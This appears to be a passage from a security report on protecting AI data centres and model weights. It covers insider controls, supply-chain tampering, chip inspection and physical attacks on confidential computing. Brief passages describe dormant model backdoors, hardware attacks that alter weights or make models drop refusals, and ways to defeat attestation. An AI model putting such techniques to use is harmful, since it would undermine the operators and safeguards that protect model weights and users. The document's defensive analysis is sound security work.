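The rule depends partly on physical controls. If two badges were enough to open the door, one person carrying a colleague's badge could get in alone, much as Ding's badge allegedly recorded him in an office when he was far away. The vestibule's anti-tailgating sensors should therefore also confirm that two people have entered, and the system should sound an alarm if one of them leaves while the other stays. Each person must also be able to see the other's work and be willing to object, which a junior technician paired with a senior manager may not be.

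If compromise were independent, the chance that both members of a random pair were compromised would be 0.5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. But insiders often have accomplices. Parekh admitted working with others, and the Loudoun charges involve two employees of the same firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces charges against three engineers accused of conspiring to take secrets from Google and other firms. If a compromised insider had even a 10% chance of recruiting an honest partner, the chance that both were compromised would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

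NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Rotation makes it harder for partners to grow close, but it can also pair people who are already accomplices. Suppose two of the 30 people at a site are working together and the owner pairs staff at random. They have a 1 in 29 chance of being paired on a given shift, and a 50% chance of being paired at least once over 20 shifts. In a crew of six, the chance over 20 shifts is 99%. An owner with a small crew should keep a list of people who may never work as a pair, such as relatives and housemates, and announce the pairs only when the shift begins.

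At a small remote site, the number of people on the night shift determines whether the rule is workable. If each person misses 5% of nights, a site that schedules two people would lack a pair on about 36 nights a year. Scheduling three would reduce that to about three nights, and would also let somebody take a meal break. Staffing the third post around the clock takes 4.2 people, which would cost $420,000 a year at $100,000 each. That is cheap for a site that holds a leading model's weights, though perhaps not for a small site running public models.

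The alternative is to lock the hall at night. If 5% of a site's 10,000 servers fail each year, an average of fewer than one fails per 12-hour night, and the repair can usually wait until morning. But a large training run can stall when a single machine fails, so the cluster would need spares that take over automatically.

Fires and leaks need an immediate response, and NIST's text tells organisations to consider emergencies when they set two-person rules. Any emergency exception gives an insider a reason to stage an emergency, so using it should alert people at another site, start extra recording and lead to an inspection of every rack within reach. A remote partner watching by camera can support this but cannot stop a theft, and does not satisfy the draft, which requires both people to be present.

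### Monitoring, privacy and resentment

The draft increases monitoring from occasional account audits at the lower levels to close observation of a custodian's dealings with protected systems at SenL-5. A team from security, legal and human resources reviews the results and can suspend someone's access. Personnel records are useful to this team because, according to NIST, some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues. NIST also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns.

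Most unhappy employees never steal anything. If an owner treated every complaint as a warning sign, staff would stop complaining and the owner would lose the information. Monitoring equipment before people avoids some of this problem. A record of opened racks, missing tools and unplanned restarts contains little about anyone's private life, and the security team would need to look at a person only when the record did not match the scheduled work.

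Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their insider safeguards to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published list could guide a malicious employee. But people can hardly consent to monitoring they don't know about. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff which activities the company records and who can read the records, but keep the thresholds that trigger an investigation secret.

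Critics of heavy controls argue that they create the resentment that leads to sabotage. Suppose a control stops a fraction b of insider attacks but raises the number of attempts by a fraction g. It reduces successful attacks only if:

(1 − b) × (1 + g) < 1

A two-person rule that stops half of all attacks would be worth having unless it doubled the number of attempts, which seems unlikely. A daily bag search that stops only 10% would do more harm than good if it raised attempts by more than about 11%. Nobody has measured how much such controls raise attempts at a compute facility, so the formula cannot settle the dispute, but it gives some reason to drop controls that are both weak and irritating. Applying the remaining controls to managers too would remove one obvious grievance.

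### When someone leaves

Several prosecuted cases of sabotage began around the time of a dismissal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced to Prison for Cyber Sabotage* describes a systems engineer at a US Army contractor who got a tip that he was about to lose his job. His sabotage included deleting all the user and administrator accounts, and the total loss exceeded $1.1 million. The company needed to remove his access before he could learn of the decision, so very few people should know about a dismissal in advance.

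Closing a departing worker's account and cancelling their badge may not keep them out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network* describes a dismissed contractor who got back in through another employee's account and caused more than $860,000 in losses. Digital Guardian reports that a network engineer trespassed at two companies, one of them a former employer, and installed devices that record keystrokes. At the second company he also made a badge in an employee's name. On the day someone leaves, the owner should change shared codes and passwords, collect keys, and check for badges that match no current worker. Guards should also know what the person looks like.

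Sabotage can also begin while the person is still employed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports a four-year sentence for a man who planted malicious code on his employer's network. At an AI company, the equivalent could be a backdoor in a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, found that such backdoors stay dormant during normal testing, and that defenders who find one cannot be certain they have removed it completely. It is therefore worth reviewing a leaver's recent changes, but safer to require a second person to approve each change as it is made.

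Dismissals are harder to manage at remote sites where staff live in company housing inside the fence. A technician who is dismissed and hands in a badge at 6 p.m. may still be living 200 metres from the data hall, with no way to reach town before morning. The owner should arrange a driver and a hotel room before the dismissal meeting.

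## Equipment compromised before it is installed

Vetting and escorts don't protect against a server that somebody altered at the factory, because it arrives as an ordinary delivery. IAPS lists hardware supply chain attacks among those that defenders have neglected, and includes cables, cooling and power systems in the equipment at risk.

### From the chip designer to the loading dock

The company that designs an AI chip usually sends the layout to a foundry, a separate company that makes the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that an attacker could change the layout files in transit or in the foundry's file store. One foundry employee with access to the files could do this alone, because normal production would then copy the change onto every chip.

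| Stage | Who could alter the server | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Design staff, suppliers of design software or ready-made circuit blocks | The logic of every chip |
| Handover and fabrication | Anyone who intercepts the layout files, a foundry employee | The logic of every chip made from those files |
| Server assembly | Factory staff, parts suppliers, counterfeiters | Components on the board, firmware |
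| Shipping | Drivers, freight brokers, thieves, intelligence services | Any machine in the load |
| Storage | Warehouse staff, burglars | Any machine in the store, with more time to work on it |
| Loading dock | Delivery drivers, receiving staff | One machine swapped for another |

Tampering earlier in the supply chain affects more machines, including machines in other companies' data centres. Someone in a warehouse can alter only a few machines at a time, but can read on the shipping label where each one is going.

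According to Eclypsium, a hardware security company, one AI server can hold components from dozens of suppliers, each running its own firmware. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an attack the company demonstrated on an Nvidia platform. The attacker starts from a network that reaches the server's management chip or its data processing unit, a second small computer that helps run the machine. From the data processing unit, the attacker can change an AI model's weights in memory in under a minute. In one test, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. The attack does require certain security settings to be off. An attacker who altered one of these chips before delivery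 would not need to break into the network first.

The building's own equipment is easier to target than servers. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so they know from the start which site each one is for. A hidden change is most likely to be in the control and monitoring electronics, since the rest of a transformer is mostly copper, steel and oil. Cooling controllers come in small batches that usually run the same firmware, so a fault in that firmware could stop the main pump and its backup together. For this reason, WilmerHale advises operators to look for redundant systems that share a vendor or firmware. Cables come by the thousand, often without serial numbers, and a plug has room for an attacker's electronics, as the $180 USB cable that RAND mentions shows.

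### Thefts on the road and false labels

Criminals already intercept data-centre shipments. They have stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, according to NBC reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. They break into the accounts of freight brokers and carriers, read the cargo lists and schedules, and collect loads while posing as a shipping company.

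IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a trailer with $13 million of server equipment that disappeared after a car struck the vehicle escorting it. The escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop, and the trailer drove on. Thieves took a second load, worth about $10 million, in much the same way while a tracking app was monitoring it. Investigators found that someone had apparently faked the load's coordinates.

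These thieves wanted goods to sell. An intelligence service with the same access could open a load, alter one machine and let the truck continue, and the owner would have no missing shipment to report. An owner should therefore treat a late delivery or a broken seal as a sign of possible tampering, even if nothing is missing.

Serial-number labels are also weak evidence of a machine's identity. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* reports that the group allegedly kept thousands of empty dummy servers to fool inspectors. Camera images show workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real machines to the dummies. Supermicro is not a defendant, and the case concerns smuggling,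 not sabotage, but swapped stickers could also fool a dock worker who checks deliveries only by scanning them. Remote attestation is a better check because it verifies the chip's identity cryptographically.

### The undocumented radios

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Inverters convert direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses, and a data centre's battery backup contains them too. In the full story, carried by TechCentral, Reuters also reported cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Its sources were two unnamed people, who would not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. In a short comment, *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the story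 "short on fact and long on innuendo".

A US highway agency told its partners that undocumented cellular radios had turned up in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems, according to the Reuters excerpt in Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure*. In January 2026, however, the US Department of Energy told the power industry that its laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that two inverters communicated in ways that differed from their documents. The department judged this unintentional and explained that such documents often list only the features the maker has switched on.

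There is fairly good evidence that some equipment contains undocumented radios, but no public proof that anyone put them there to do harm. Whatever the intent, the owner of an isolated facility should check every delivery for radios and remove or disable them, because a forgotten maintenance radio in a battery cabinet bridges the air gap just as well as one planted by a spy.

### What inspectors can find inside a chip

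A radio module is large enough to see, but a change to a chip's logic can involve only a few of its millions of cells, small standard circuits that each perform one logical operation. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes by comparing microscope images with the design files.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on four finished chips. The researchers could not add malicious circuits to them, so Moos changed the design files instead, which created the same mismatch between file and chip that tampering would have caused. He made ten changes per chip, adding some cells and replacing others. His colleagues did not know what to look for or where. They milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layers, photographed those layers with a scanning electron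 microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the files.

| Feature size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software flagged 554 cells, of which 37 were real changes, so an analyst would have to check about 15 cells for each real change. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The software missed three changes, all of them replaced cells on the smallest chip.

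This method would be very hard to scale up to an AI accelerator. The 28-nanometre images cover just under one square millimetre, while a large accelerator covers about 800. At the same pace, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a single chip, and current accelerators have much smaller features. Ruhr University Bochum says that microscopes built specially for imaging chips exist, so a well-funded laboratory could do better, though probably not well enough to make this a routine check.

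Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 with an improved method, which caught all 40 original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. They also found that some pairs of cells look identical from the back but do opposite things, such as passing a signal on or inverting it, so better matching cannot tell them apart. The 28-nanometre design library had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. The researchers swapped two cells in the design of a small processor, which made it treat every program as if it had the highest privileges.

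The test used design files and existing images, without manufacturing the processor, and more expensive microscopy might tell the cells apart. The practical remedy is for the chip designer to leave out the look-alike pairs, which would make the chip only slightly larger or slower. The owner of a compute facility can only ask whether the designer has done so.

Testers can also leave the chip intact and compare its power use or other signals with those of a reference chip they trust. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the smallest change this method can detect is 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, a change involving a few million could go unnoticed. The method also fails if the attacker changed the layout files, because the reference chip would carry the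 same change.

### How many machines to inspect

Opening a chip destroys it, and even non-destructive checks such as X-rays take time, so an owner inspects a sample. The chance that the sample exposes at least one altered unit is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − d × n / N)ᴷ

- N is the number of units delivered, and n is the number inspected, chosen at random.
- K is the number of altered units.
- d is the chance that an inspector recognises an altered unit.

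The table assumes a delivery of 10,000 units.

| Altered units | 300 inspected, perfect inspection | 300 inspected, inspectors recognise half | Perfect inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 300 |
| 20 | 46% | 26% | 1,400 |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 9,500 |

If inspection destroyed the chips, at $30,000 each, the sample of 300 would cost $9 million and the sample of 4,500 $135 million. Sampling defends well against an attacker who alters 1% of a delivery, but poorly against one who alters five machines.

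The same arithmetic applies to the Department of Energy's inspection of 30 inverters. Even if they were a random sample and the laboratories could recognise every malicious radio, there would be a 5% chance of finding none when about one inverter in ten had been altered.

What makes inspection hard depends on where the attack happens. If an attacker alters the layout files, every chip contains the change, so inspectors need only one sample, but they may be unable to see the change in it. If an attacker adds a device in a warehouse, an X-ray or a trained inspector could find it, but only on the few machines the attacker reached.

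**Random allocation** makes late attacks harder and costs almost nothing. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 servers will go into the weight enclave. If the supplier ships those 500 in a labelled batch, an attacker needs to alter only one. If the owner's staff draw them at random after delivery, an attacker who altered five servers has a 23% chance of getting at least one into the enclave. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker would have to alter 59 servers, and inspecting 300 servers at random would then find at least one of them 83% of the time, assuming the inspection never misses an alteration. The owner's staff should also choose the inspection sample, since a supplier who picks it can leave out the altered machines.

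This doesn't help with a transformer or a chiller, because the owner buys only a few and each has a fixed place. It is also weaker against sabotage, because an altered server might do enough damage anywhere in the building. For one-off equipment, it is better to inspect every unit, at the factory if possible, before the maker closes the case.

### Buying, shipping and accepting

Owners first need to know who their suppliers are. Thiergart and colleagues want owners to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical their products are, and to assess them continuously against the same criteria. The NIST text they build on extends the assessment to foreign ownership and to how well each supplier checks its subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues also want owners to buy from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers to keep out counterfeits.

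WilmerHale would write much of this into the supply contract. The supplier would have to disclose where equipment and firmware come from, list the components, authenticate its updates, and report weaknesses and incidents. The owner would keep the right to audit, test, substitute and terminate. These terms would oblige an honest supplier to tell the owner about a problem it discovered, but a hostile supplier could still lie about all of it.

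Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that all the equipment is compromised but more likely that some of it is. If each of two controller suppliers independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are, and that all the cooling could fail together, is 0.04%. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 4%, which is worse if a single bad controller is enough to let an attacker into the servers. Two suppliers therefore make sense for pumps and controllers on a separate network. For equipment that handles model weights, one well-examined supplier may be safer, except where the two products work in series, as with the paired encryptors between sites.

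The hijackings suggest some cheap precautions for shipping. The owner can ask the carrier for the driver's photograph through a separate channel and check it at pickup. A second tracker hidden inside the load makes it harder to fake the coordinates. Staff can record the seal numbers before departure and check whether the journey took longer than the distance requires, such as 13 hours for a ten-hour drive.

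Thiergart and colleagues want a sample of accelerators tested before acceptance to confirm that the memory isolation keeps the host computer out, that the chip produces valid attestations, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. They also call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. Computer Weekly's *Angriffe auf Hardware*, based on an analysis by the computer maker Dell, adds checks of serial numbers and component lists against a verified reference state.

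Software can run some of these checks on every machine, so firmware checks need not rely on a sample. An owner can reload the manufacturer's signed firmware on all 10,000 servers before connecting them to anything. But a compromised management chip could report a successful update without making it, so some machines still need a check with equipment that reads the firmware memory directly.

### Long roads and spare parts

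A truck might reach site A from an airport warehouse within an hour, while the same load might take two days to reach site B, with an overnight stop. The longer route gives an attacker more handovers to exploit and more time alone with the load, and if there is only one access road, the attacker knows where the load must pass. The owner can shorten the exposed part of the route by taking delivery at a staging warehouse in a city, close to inspectors and laboratories. Staff then open and test the equipment, reseal it, and drive it the rest of the way themselves.

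Remote sites also keep more spares, because a replacement takes longer to arrive. If 5% of site B's 10,000 servers fail each year, it needs about 42 replacements a month, so with monthly deliveries it would want perhaps 60 in stock. Spares are attractive to an attacker because they sit for weeks in a room that gets less attention than the data hall, and technicians install them in a hurry, often without repeating the tests done on delivery.

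An insider could cause a fault so that an altered spare is installed in a particular rack. Picking spares at random and reloading their firmware before use both make this difficult. The spares store also needs the same two-person rule as the hall. A part with only one spare, such as a pump controller, can't be picked at random, so the spare needs a sealed case that shows whether it has been opened.

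Keeping too few spares is also dangerous. During an outage, the owner will be tempted to accept whatever arrives first, and an attacker who caused the outage can predict the order. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The report adds that China would then probably delay the replacement parts. The published version redacts the details of the attack, so outsiders cannot check the figures. Deliberate delay is still plausible, because a supplier can slow a shipment without anyone proving intent.

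### Moving supply away from China

IAPS recommends that governments find out which data-centre components come from China and shift their supply to more trusted places, to prevent tampering and remove China's power to withhold parts. Experts cited by Reuters say Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies.

The United States tried to restrict foreign-produced inverters in 2026, and the result shows how hard this is. In July, the Federal Communications Commission added inverters produced in any foreign country, not just China, to its list of national security threats (Touriño Jacobo, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, 2026). Less than a month later, the agency substantially narrowed the restriction but tightened the rules for the inverters it still covered (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*,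 2026). The revision exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit and extended the restriction to wired ones (Touriño Jacobo, *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones*, 2026).

The law firm Steptoe notes that importers can keep selling models the agency had already authorised, which may receive firmware updates until at least January 2029. The fact that these models can be bought legally is not evidence that they are safe. A separate executive order in August bans grid equipment such as transformers and circuit breakers from designated countries, according to pv magazine USA's *All Federal news*. WilmerHale cautions that the order's reach depends on the equipment and on Department of Energy decisions, and that it excludes local distribution facilities, so it may not apply to everything on a data-centre campus.

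pv magazine USA's *U.S. inverter market faces policy, supply headwinds despite safe harbor pipeline* (2026) cites an industry forecast that large US-made inverters will cost more than imports while domestic suppliers mature, and that the country will still need imports to meet demand. It also reports the Department of Energy's view that badly configured domestic equipment can pose a threat. A controller assembled in the US may run firmware written abroad, so WilmerHale advises owners to trace where a product is designed, programmed, updated and serviced, as well as where it is assembled. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme makes chips under special safeguards, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

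It makes sense to switch to non-Chinese suppliers for parts that run software and can either stop the site or reach its servers, and to worry less about the rest. Suppose a campus buys $500 million of power and cooling equipment, including $10 million of controllers and communication modules. A 20% premium on everything would cost $100 million, while a 50% premium on the electronics alone would cost $5 million and address most of the risk of tampering. The site would still depend on China for heavy parts, so the risk of delay would remain. Buying a spare transformer before a crisis may protect the owner better than switching to a new supplier with a three-year waiting list.

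## Tampering with hardware already on site

An owner who inspects every delivery still has to protect the machines once they are in the racks. The technician in site B's design basis threat has a valid badge and ten minutes alone with a rack, which is long enough to pull out a part or plug in a device. Someone who can keep a server open for an hour or two, perhaps under cover of a repair, can do more.

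| What the person does | What they could gain | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Takes out a drive or an accelerator | Hardware to sell, and any unencrypted data on the drive | A missing part, or a server that stops responding |
| Adds a device to a port or cable | Continuing access, or a copy of unencrypted traffic | An unfamiliar device, a brief loss of connection |
| Alters firmware | Control that survives a reinstalled operating system | A failed signature check, an unplanned restart |
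| Reads data in memory | Encryption keys, users' text or parts of a model | A server that is off for longer than its repair needs |

An accelerator's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who removes a chip can sell it but can't recover the model's weights from it. To read the weights from memory, an attacker has to do so while the server is running.

### Confidential computing, secure boot and attestation

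Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, so that whoever administers the machine cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the arrangement for Intel server processors and Nvidia accelerators. In a facility with a single owner, a key server (a separate machine that holds the key to the encrypted weights) would check the results. The steps are roughly these:

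1. The server powers up. Each protected chip starts from a key that its manufacturer fixed in the hardware, and loads firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. This is secure boot.
2. The hardware takes a measurement of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. The processor creates an encrypted area of memory for the protected program. The server's main operating system does not have the key to it.
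4. The processor and the accelerator each sign a report of their measurements with a private key. This is remote attestation.
5. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the approved software. Only then does it send the key to the weights.
6. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and between accelerators.

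Secure boot prevents a machine from running unsigned firmware, and attestation lets someone elsewhere check what it is running. An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the machine also needs rollback protection, which rejects versions numbered below a stored minimum. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) write that secure boot does not fully resist physical attacks, because electrical interference can make an unprotected device accept firmware it should reject.

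Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to authenticate each other before they exchange data. If a technician swapped in an accelerator without a valid identity, the others would not exchange data with it.

### Why vendors leave out the person at the rack

Vendors designed these protections mainly for cloud customers who distrust the provider's software and administrators but trust the physical security of its building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) places attacks that require opening the server's case outside the standard threat model. Speed and capacity also influenced the design. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel weakened its memory encryption when it moved from personal computers to servers, so that it could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

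In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation reports on Intel's SGX system |
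| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on newer Intel servers, and keys in protected memory on newer AMD servers |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and Chuang and colleagues. Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. At under $1,000, it is within the budget of RAND's amateur category, though designing these attacks took university teams.

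Both vendors treated the attacks as out of scope. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for Battering RAM or WireTap. It recommended an integrity mode on its newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail then succeeded against newer processors, but Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

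Vendors may fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access, which the company patched in December 2025 although it fell outside the threat model. Firmware could fix that flaw, but the memory attacks exploit the encryption engine inside the processor, which Intel has indicated no update can change, according to Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is not currently realistic.

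The vendors' position is defensible, but it leaves the owner responsible for securing the rack. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff among those who could carry out Battering RAM and says the attack leaves no trace. It may leave none in the software, but staff normally have to switch a server off to reach its memory, so an operator could look for signs of tampering by comparing every shutdown with the repair schedule. Since TEE.fail also needed control of the operating system, an owner can make that attack harder by never giving one person both the keys to the rack and an administrator's password.

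An attacker who steals an attestation key from one machine can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine one, and the key server might send it the weights. Chuang and colleagues even passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from an accelerator in a different computer. They suggest accepting only processors on a list of machines in secure locations. This would not help if the stolen key came from a machine on the list, so the key server should also accept requests only over the internal network and raise an alarm if two machines present the same identity.

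### What is known about AI accelerators

Attacks on server processors matter for AI because AI accelerators partly depend on those processors for security. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the processor's protected area instead of the accelerators' own controls.

Researchers disagree about how exposed the accelerator's own memory is. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a design for keeping users' data apart, treats it as resistant to common physical attack tools. *CloakLM* (2026) assumes that an attacker with physical access can extract a model's raw data from that memory or from the network, and scrambles the layout to make the data harder to reassemble. It seems plausible that the memory resists attacks with cheap equipment, because it sits inside the chip's package and has no slot where someone could insert a device.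 A state laboratory might still extract the data, so scrambling is a sensible second layer of protection.

Links between chips are easier to reach than the memory inside the chips. *CloakLM* cites an earlier attack that perfectly reconstructed a neural network by observing the traffic between processor and accelerator. Encrypting those links is therefore worthwhile even if an owner doubts the rest of confidential computing.

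In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used physical access to small Nvidia computers, of the kind found in robots, to make running language models answer requests they would normally refuse. They did not test data-centre accelerators. Such an attack can alter a model's behaviour without changing the stored copy, so comparing the weights on disk with a trusted original would not reveal the tampering.

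Outsiders have trouble checking how strong Nvidia's protections are because the system is proprietary and complex, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found when they reconstructed its design. An owner should treat confidential computing as strong protection against a compromised administrator but weak against a skilled person who has opened the server.

### Seals and tamper evidence

Tamper resistance makes equipment hard to alter. Tamper evidence makes alterations visible afterwards, and tamper response makes the equipment react to a break-in, usually by erasing its keys. Tamper evidence may be enough against a planted device, which loses much of its value once someone finds it. It does much less against the theft of model weights, because the owner cannot recall a stolen copy.

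A numbered seal across a server's case is the cheapest way to detect that someone has opened it. Someone with time and practice may lift a seal and replace it, or apply a forged copy. An insider with access to unused seals could more easily put on a new one. The owner should lock up the spares, keep the list of seal numbers at another site, and photograph each seal when staff apply it.

A seal also reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. If each check takes one minute, inspecting 10,000 servers takes 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person. On that schedule, a broken seal would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. One person could check just the 500 servers in the weight enclave every day, in a little over eight hours.

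Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but argue that it would be hard to do so undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. This is a good argument for inspectors verifying a treaty, since a country would have to alter many chips to gain much, but a poor one for an owner protecting weights, since a thief may need only one machine. If inspectors notice one in 20 well-forged seals, they have a 99% chance of catching someone who has altered 100 machines but only a 5% chance of catching someone who has altered one.

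*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspections can only be so thorough, and that hardware should ideally prevent tampering. The owner would then not have to trust everyone who can touch a server.

### The four FIPS 140-3 levels

The usual benchmark for such hardware is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store and use encryption keys. Its physical security requirements become stricter over four levels.

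| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality parts, with no special protection |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings, or locks that resist picking |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects a break-in from any direction and erases keys at once, with protection against deliberately induced faults |

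In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the encryptors on links between sites. The rating covers only the module, so a Level 3 encryptor protects its own keys but not the server beside it. They separately ask for tamper protection on the accelerators in a weight enclave.

No enclosure of FIPS 140 Level 4 quality yet exists for a large AI accelerator. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate how much it would cost to defeat each one.

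### Enclosures for accelerators

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a second processor that can check how the chip is used. This is meant to let a developer or country prove claims about its AI work without revealing the details. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs those claims. The designers could also make it disable the chip permanently.

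Petrie and Aarne examine how to build an enclosure that detects tampering. A fine electrical mesh in the walls would change its readings if someone cut through it, and a battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. The enclosure could also derive its cryptographic key from measurements of its own walls, so damaging them would destroy the key even without a battery. That method may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless faster sensors are added.

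Heat is the main engineering obstacle, because a single accelerator can give off 1,200 watts. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure, which a designer could fill with metal foam that blocks any direct line of sight. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

A simpler version that only shows tampering would probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and Petrie and Aarne think it could be quicker to build. It could use the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. Most data centres already have such cameras.

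Enclosures that respond to tampering can also be triggered by mistake. If 10,000 enclosures each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the site would have about ten a year. If the enclosures responded by erasing keys, reloading them might take an hour. But if each alarm destroyed eight accelerators at $30,000 each, false alarms would cost $2.4 million a year. A saboteur could cause the same damage by shaking or drilling a few cases.

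An owner who fears theft should therefore choose enclosures that erase keys but leave the chips intact, and keep a copy of the keys elsewhere. Permanent disablement makes more sense under a treaty, because a government might openly tear off the enclosure to escape its commitments.

### Repairs that open the enclosure

If 5% of a site's 10,000 servers fail each year, technicians make about 500 repairs, or ten a week. Each repair in the rack breaks a seal or opens an enclosure for a legitimate reason, which gives a dishonest technician cover for tampering. With one server per enclosure, 500 repairs expose 500 servers, but with eight per enclosure they expose up to 4,000. Petrie and Aarne note that larger enclosures are still probably faster to design and deploy, because they do not have to fit tightly around a particular chip.

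**Escorted repair** keeps the work in the hall under the two-person rule. If each job takes two people two hours, a year's repairs take 2,000 staff hours, about one full-time job. After each repair, the pair should reload the signed firmware, run attestation, and record the new seal number. The weakness is that a tired escort on the ninth repair of the week may miss a small added part.

**Swapping sealed units** removes the need to open anything in the hall. A technician replaces the whole server with a sealed spare, and staff repair the faulty one at a bench under cameras. Sixty spare servers at $400,000 each would cost $24 million, far more than a shelf of spare parts. A faulty unit sent back to the manufacturer spends weeks out of the owner's sight, so when it returns it should go to an ordinary hall, never to the weight enclave.

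**Leaving failures in place** means that no one opens an enclosure until the hardware is retired. As with a sealed vessel on the seabed, the owner has to buy extra servers at the start. To have 10,000 working after four years at a 5% annual failure rate, the owner needs 10,000 / 0.95⁴, or about 12,300. The extra 2,300 would cost more than $900 million, so for most sites this policy is too expensive to apply everywhere. Petrie and Aarne say the policy is simpler to apply in a design like Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in a grid like the one Google uses, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

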